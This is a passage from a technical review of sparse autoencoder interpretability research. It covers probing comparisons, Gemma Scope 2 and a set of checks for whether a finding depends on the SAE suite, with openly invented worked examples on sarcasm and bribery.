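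OpenAI's latents and the neurons scored nearly the same, but probably neither succeeded in changing the country while keeping the continent. At layer 1, Chaudhary and Geiger's method swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country, and the model then gave the original continent only 46% of the time. Swapping that many neurons is close to swapping the entire vector, which also leaves the continent right whenever the two cities are on the same continent. OpenAI's latents changed the country in 95% of cases but kept the continent in only 51%.

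The differences between the SAEs show how much a result like this depends on the suite. When the SAE's unedited reconstruction replaced the activation at layer 1, 95% of the model's answers about cities stayed correct with OpenAI's SAE, but only about half did with Bloom's. Reconstruction error probably explains much of Bloom's low score, then. The test also covers only 40 cities and one old language model, and Chaudhary and Geiger don't report the SAEs' widths or L0 in the main text.

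DAS trains on the distinction being tested, so we can't fault an unsupervised dictionary for scoring lower. But the DAS result shows that GPT-2 small has separate directions for country and continent at these layers, and none of the four SAEs isolated them well.

### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

Smith and colleagues say that their probing results alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also considered the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, along with a study in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs clearly beat other methods. They made research on improving SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

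The DeepMind team continued to expect SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, and still released Gemma Scope 2 that year. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the study of 113 datasets, limits its verdict to current SAEs. Nanda (2025) later described a wider change in the DeepMind team's approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks with today's models.

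### What Gemma Scope 2 might change

Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs follow the fine-tuning recipe that Smith and colleagues recommend, so we should expect them to detect harmful intent better than the original Gemma Scope SAEs did. However, on Gemma 2 9B, the same recipe still left a gap between SAEs and simpler baselines.

The evidence on the suite's other changes is less encouraging or missing. Kantamneni and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among the eight designs they compared and found no significant benefit for probing. Matryoshka SAEs could still help with a broad concept whose general latent would otherwise miss some cases because of absorption. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of the penalty on latents that fire often, but only for reconstruction and interpretability. They say they did not evaluate it extensively on tasks such as probing or steering.

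*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to steer the 12B chat model as it answers competition mathematics and science questions. The steering experiment amplifies the three latents at layer 22 most strongly associated with reasoning text. The SAEs have 16,384 latents and a small L0. Higher L0 values gave better probes in Gemma Scope, so a result at this setting can't be assumed to hold for the denser SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. The experiment compares the steered model with the unmodified one, not with a prompt or a supervised direction, so it doesn't test whether an SAE is worth using over a simpler method.

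A more direct test would repeat the harmful-intent experiment on a Gemma 3 chat model, with linear probes on the raw activations and SAE probes at the lowest and highest L0 values in the suite. If the gap stayed about the same at both L0 values, sparsity would probably not explain it.

### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results for SAEs come from testing them on the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, a researcher starts with a known concept and looks for the best way to detect or add it. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has neither the labelled examples needed to train a linear probe nor the description needed to write a prompt. An SAE can give that auditor a list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to look for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs or that predict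 health outcomes.

Some of the best evidence that SAEs can reveal flaws in a dataset comes from the negative studies. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones very well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score partly depended on SAEs. They also point out that researchers can check a dataset this way with an SAE from any suitable model, even if the final probe is for a different model.

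Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Latent 369585 in the million-latent SAE was active on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The majority vote of three language models disagreed with the labels on 25% of 1,000 CoLA sentences. On the sentences where the labels were wrong, the single latent agreed with the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

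Smith and colleagues could also find the wrongly labelled sentences in CoLA with logistic regression, so the SAE wasn't strictly necessary. In another dataset, they learned from a punctuation latent that machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They could reach the same conclusion by running the ordinary classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly, but they tried this only after they knew from the latent what to look for. A classifier also gives only one direction, which may mix several accidental patterns, whereas an SAE can list them separately. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks without an SAE, except by reading the prompts themselves.

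SAEs may also help when researchers can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made this argument in the discussion of the DeepMind report. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the available data, a supervised method can't learn to separate them. With an SAE, a researcher can pick out the latents that appear to be about gender and remove them. Marks acknowledges that a simpler method, deleting certain tokens from the text, also works well on this task, so the example doesn't yet show that SAEs are needed.

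Peng and colleagues' distinction is sound, but the negative results still matter for discovery. An auditor reading a list of latents can only discover concepts that have a recognizable latent. The linear probe could detect harmful intent almost perfectly from Gemma 2 9B's activations, yet no single latent in the original suite captured it well. An auditor who didn't already have the concept in mind could have read the whole dictionary without finding it. Poor descriptions add to the problem because auditors rely on them, and in *AxBench* they often failed to identify the right latent.

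SAEs should also be compared with simpler ways of discovering concepts. An auditor could read a sample of the data or ask a language model to describe how two sets of texts differ, and both take far less work than training a suite. A good test would be to plant several hidden patterns in a model or dataset, then count how many patterns each method finds in the same amount of time and how many false leads it produces. Users who find a possible concept through an SAE latent can collect labelled examples of it and train a linear probe, which will usually detect the concept more reliably than the latent does.

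## Checking whether a finding depends on the suite

An author or reviewer can run five checks to find out whether a finding comes from the language model or from the SAE, starting with the one that takes the least work. Each check rules out a different mistake, so how many are needed depends on the paper's claims.

| Check | What it needs | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Test the label on new text | the SAE and a few hundred short texts | the label is too broad, or the latent misses many cases |
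| Compare with a randomly initialized model | a copy of the model with random weights; for the full version, a new SAE | the latent only reflects which words are in the text |
| Repeat the search in other released SAEs | more downloads | the latent exists at only one width, L0 or seed |
| Intervene on the model | a GPU that can run the model | the model doesn't use what the latent detects |
| Train or fine-tune an SAE | hours to weeks of GPU time | the finding depends on the makers' training choices |

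### Testing a label on new text

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two machine-written labels that failed. Neuronpedia's label for latent 1943 was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate the latent, which responds to code in the Dart programming language. Latent 31936 had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to promote its own labelling method, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

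A label can also fit a latent's stored examples even though the latent is inactive on many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without labels. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the latent.

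They applied the test to the million-latent Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. To check that the generated texts were fair, they had human raters compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable, against 83% for real activating texts.

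Ten texts give a rough estimate. A latent that responds to 80% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82, though not the 23. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude about four fifths of the latents they sampled, mostly because the latents were too rare or inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. The results therefore describe the simpler, more common latents.

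For a single latent, we can write more texts and control their wording. Suppose a paper claims that a latent detects backtracking, where a writer notices a mistake and changes course. Such passages often contain "wait", so we need both backtracking and other text, each with and without the word. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used controls like these. With the cue words removed, the backtracking latents of two ordinary SAEs were active on fewer than 5% of the passages, compared with 66% for latents from an SAE trained on longer chunks of text.

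*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests for the opposite mistake, a latent that is active without the concept. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the words and short phrases on which the latent is most active.
2. Insert a few of them into text that contains no reasoning, and measure how much the latent's activation rises.
3. If it barely rises, ask a language model to write texts that activate the latent without any reasoning, and to paraphrase reasoning texts until the latent is inactive.

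Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few words activated 45 to 90% of the candidate "reasoning" latents. None of the remaining latents that the researchers examined passed the third step. The insertion test is somewhat harsh, because a stray "wait" may lead the model to predict a change of direction. A latent that stays active on paraphrases without the word is a stronger candidate than the insertion result alone suggests.

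A claim that covers more than English should be tested on more than English text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, these latents were inactive on 7% of English rewordings, 26% of Serbian versions in Latin script, and 35% of the same Serbian text in Cyrillic. The study looked only at the last token of each sentence and didn't check whether a related latent was active instead, so the concept may still have been present.

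If a latent is active on all ten of our test texts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If it were active on all of 50 texts, the upper limit would be about 6%.

When a label fails, we can write a better one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows a language model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't, with the active tokens marked, so that the new label has to distinguish the two sets. We can also test whether a latent is interpretable without labeling it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes intruder detection, in which a judge sees several texts that activate the latent and has to pick out the one among them that doesn't.

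### Comparing with a random model

A latent can pass these tests and still reflect nothing that the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
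- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- a control that feeds the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that no word looks the same twice.

The SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and were trained on 100 million tokens. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then tried to distinguish texts with the latent's active tokens marked from texts with other tokens marked. Heap and colleagues scored the result by AUROC.

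On the larger models, the scores for trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider for the smallest model. In the paper's printed examples from layer 0, two latents from the trained 6.9B model score 0.96 and 0.97, and two from the control score 0.50. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens, tried for two of the models, gave similar results.

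As with the random version of GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, the likely reason is that random layers still pass on which word they received. One latent in a 6.9B model with random weights but trained embeddings, for example, is active on "small", and its explanation is about adjectives of size. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of word directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives another sparse sum:

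$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = \sum_i a_i\,(W f_i)$$

An SAE can then find the new directions $W f_i$ and the words associated with them. Random layers may also make activations sparser than their input, and Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more.

They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They tested one model family, mostly with one kind of SAE, and their claim concerns average scores. Token entropy, which measures how evenly a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, did separate the trained model from the random ones. It increased with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones, where most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that activated on many different tokens and still fitted their explanations.

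Token entropy is a quick first check because it needs only the latent's activating texts. A random network could have produced a latent that responds to one word, but is much less likely to have produced one that responds to many different words with a shared meaning.

Next, we randomize the language model's weights and fit a linear probe to its activations on our test texts. If the probe separates the texts about as well as the latent does in the real model, the texts differ in their wording, and we need better ones. The full control requires training a new SAE on the random model and repeating the search, since a released SAE only fits the trained model's activations. It makes sense to postpone the full control until we are training an SAE anyway.

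Korznikov and colleagues instead put the randomness in the SAE, training on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while keeping each decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. When they froze the decoder completely, the variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs fell from 85% to 58%, and the editing score of BatchTopK SAEs fell to around 0.6. Learning the directions therefore does help, but benchmark scores are weak evidence for a latent.

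### Other SAEs and interventions

The third check is to repeat the search in SAEs with a neighbouring width, with the lowest and highest L0, and with another seed if the suite has one. Repeating it in an SAE from a different maker is better still.

Each search should use separate texts for choosing the latent and for scoring it. Suppose we have ten texts with a concept and ten without, and every latent has a one in two chance of being active on each text, whatever its content. A given latent then has a one in a million chance of separating the two groups perfectly, but in an SAE with 131,072 latents, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one does. Real latents are less regular than this, but they can also match a concept by chance, and the risk of choosing one that does grows with every SAE we add to the search.

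An intervention tests the model directly. We remove the latent's direction from the activations, or add it, and measure whether the relevant behaviour changes while other behaviour stays the same. As in the entity study, we compare the results with those from intervening on other latents from the same layer, matched for strength. A few dozen latents are enough for this comparison.

An intervention can also support a finding that fails to replicate. If removing the latent's direction has a specific effect, the model uses something along that direction, even if no other SAE has a latent for it.

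### What it costs to train one SAE

Korznikov and colleagues report that an SAE with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours on one A100, a common data-centre GPU, for 500 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for most widths in Gemma Scope, 16 times as many. For Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents, running the model up to the middle layer takes roughly four times as much arithmetic per token, and training the SAE about three times as much. Using the higher figure and assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, we get:

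| SAE | Tokens | Time on one A100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 latents | 500 million | 12 hours | $24 |
| the same | 8 billion | 8 days | about $400 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 latents | 500 million | 2 days | about $100 |
| the same | 8 billion | about a month | about $1,500 |

Only the first time in the table is a published figure. The two-day figure is roughly consistent with a result from Heap and colleagues, who needed 70 hours to train and evaluate eight SAEs, one at every fourth layer of the 6.9B Pythia model, on 100 million tokens each. That is just under nine hours per SAE, or about 44 hours for 500 million tokens.

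The actual cost will be higher, because first attempts fail and a JumpReLU SAE may need several runs to reach a particular L0. A TopK SAE doesn't need repeated runs to reach a chosen L0. Storage is a bigger obstacle if we copy Google's method of saving all the activations first. Ghosh and colleagues instead generated activations during training and discarded them after use. The SAELens library can train SAEs as well as load them, so a small group doesn't have to write its own training code.

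If a $100 SAE has the latent we are looking for, that strongly supports the finding, because everything about its training differs from the original's. If the latent is missing, the short training may be the reason, since latents take far longer to settle than reconstruction does.

Fine-tuning a released SAE takes less compute than training a new one, and it can test whether a finding depends on the training text. For example, if a latent is inactive on Portuguese, we can train the SAE further on Portuguese text and see whether the latent becomes active. But the fine-tuned SAE, like the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, isn't an independent replication of the SAE it started from.

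However much money they have, outsiders can't train an SAE or a probe on a closed model such as GPT-4, randomize its weights or intervene on it. They can test how the model behaves, or study an open model from the same developer, though those results would describe the open model. A developer could help without releasing weights by running texts that outsiders submit and returning the latents' activations.

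### First case: a paper claims that a latent exists

Suppose a paper reports that Gemma 2 9B has a latent for sarcasm. The latent is in the layer 20 residual-stream SAE with 131,072 latents, and its stored examples are sarcastic product reviews. All the results below are invented.

We write 200 new reviews, half of them with phrases that often signal sarcasm, such as "oh, great":

| Reviews (50 of each) | Latent active on |
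|---|---|
| Sarcastic, with a stock phrase | 47 |
| Sarcastic, without one | 29 |
| Sincere, with a stock phrase | 11 |
| Sincere, without one | 1 |

The phrases clearly affect whether the latent is active, but it is also active on 58% of the sarcastic reviews without them and on only 22% of the sincere reviews with them. If those figures had been 8% and 80%, an afternoon's work would have been enough to reject the claim that the latent responds to sarcasm.

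A probe on a randomized copy of the model gets an AUROC of 0.55 on the two middle groups, so the words alone barely predict the label. We find latents with similar directions at widths of 65,536 and 262,144, and they detect 50 to 60% of the sarcastic reviews that contain no stock phrases.

Finally, we ask the chat version of the model whether each reviewer liked the product. Removing the latent's direction lowers the model's accuracy on sarcastic reviews from 88% to 70% and leaves its accuracy on sincere ones at 95%. Removing the directions of 30 other latents, one at a time, never lowers accuracy on the sarcastic reviews below 86%.

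We accept the paper with a narrower claim. Gemma 2 9B has a direction at layer 20 that helps it recognize sarcasm, and the latent detects a little over half of the sarcastic cases that lack a stock phrase. We would need to train an SAE only if the paper claimed that the latent is the model's own unit for sarcasm, and even several matching SAEs might not be enough to establish that.

### Second case: a paper claims that a concept is missing

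Another paper searches the same SAE for bribery. No latent's label mentions bribery, and no latent is active on more than a third of 40 passages that describe a bribe without using the word. The paper concludes that Gemma 2 9B has no concept of bribery.

One good latent was enough to support the sarcasm claim, whatever other SAEs contained. To support this claim, the authors would have to rule out every way the model could have the concept without their noticing. They searched only one of the model's 126 sites, so the concept could be at another. Even at the site they searched, it could be split across several latents, absorbed by narrower ones, too weak to pass a threshold, or part of the reconstruction error.

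We can estimate how much an unsuccessful search should change our minds. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the model has the concept and that it doesn't. Let $r$ be the probability that the SAE has a recognizable latent for a concept the model has, and assume that we never mistake another latent for it. After finding nothing, the probability that the model has the concept is

$$\frac{1 - r}{(1 - r) + 1}$$

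If $r$ is 0.9, this is 9%, and the search provides strong evidence. If $r$ is 0.09, as for the JumpReLU SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, it is 48%, and the search provides almost no evidence. Nobody knows $r$ for a real model, and it is probably lower for rare concepts.

Searching more SAEs would help only slowly, because they tend to miss the same things. A supervised probe is a better test, since it doesn't depend on any dictionary:

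1. Write 300 pairs of passages that differ only in whether a payment is a bribe. In one, a builder pays an inspector the standard fee for a report; in the other, he pays the same amount to have cracks left out of it.
2. Run the model on 200 of the pairs, record its activations at every layer, and fit a linear probe at each.
3. Choose the best layer using some of these pairs, then test that probe on the remaining 100, which should come from different settings, such as sport and elections.
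4. Repeat this on a copy of the model with random weights, and again on the real model for a concept of similar difficulty that it definitely has, such as whether a payment is a refund.

If the probe scores 0.96 on the new settings and the one on the random copy scores 0.64, the paper's conclusion is wrong. The evidence then supports only the claim that this SAE has no single latent that detects bribery well. This outcome wouldn't be unusual, since a probe on the same model detected harmful intent almost perfectly where single latents did badly.

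If the bribery probe had scored 0.60 at every layer and the refund probe 0.95, the authors would have a good case that Gemma 2 9B doesn't represent bribery in a way a linear method can read. They should also ask the model directly whether each passage describes a bribe. If it answers correctly, it must compute this somewhere, perhaps in a form the probe can't detect.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model has one feature for bribery, because the probe may combine separate features for payments, officials and secrecy. To make the stronger claim, an author would have to intervene on the probe's direction and check that only judgements about bribery change.

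### What developers could release

Several of these checks are expensive only because the suite leaves something out.

| Release item | What it would let outsiders do | Suites that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with other seeds | see whether a latent recurs | Gemma Scope 2, for one width and L0 in each group |
| Training code | retrain with one setting changed | Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 small release; Google offers a tutorial notebook |
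| Training text | separate gaps in the text from gaps in the model | Llama Scope uses a public dataset; Google describes its pretraining text but doesn't publish it |
| Examples and labels for each latent | find candidates and spot poor labels | both Gemma Scope suites, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, through Neuronpedia |
| Sensitivity of each latent | know how often a latent misses its own kind of text | none |
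| SAEs trained on a randomized copy of the model | run the random-model control without training | none |

On the Gemma Scope 2 landing page, McDougall and colleagues link to a Google notebook that shows how to train a JumpReLU SAE in two common programming frameworks.

The last two items would take a developer little work compared with building the suite. Measuring sensitivity requires generating ten texts per latent, and the developer could start with the narrowest SAEs. A randomized control at one layer, with the same width and L0 as an SAE in the suite, would add one training run to several hundred. Reviewers could then ask authors to report whether their search finds an equally good latent in the control.
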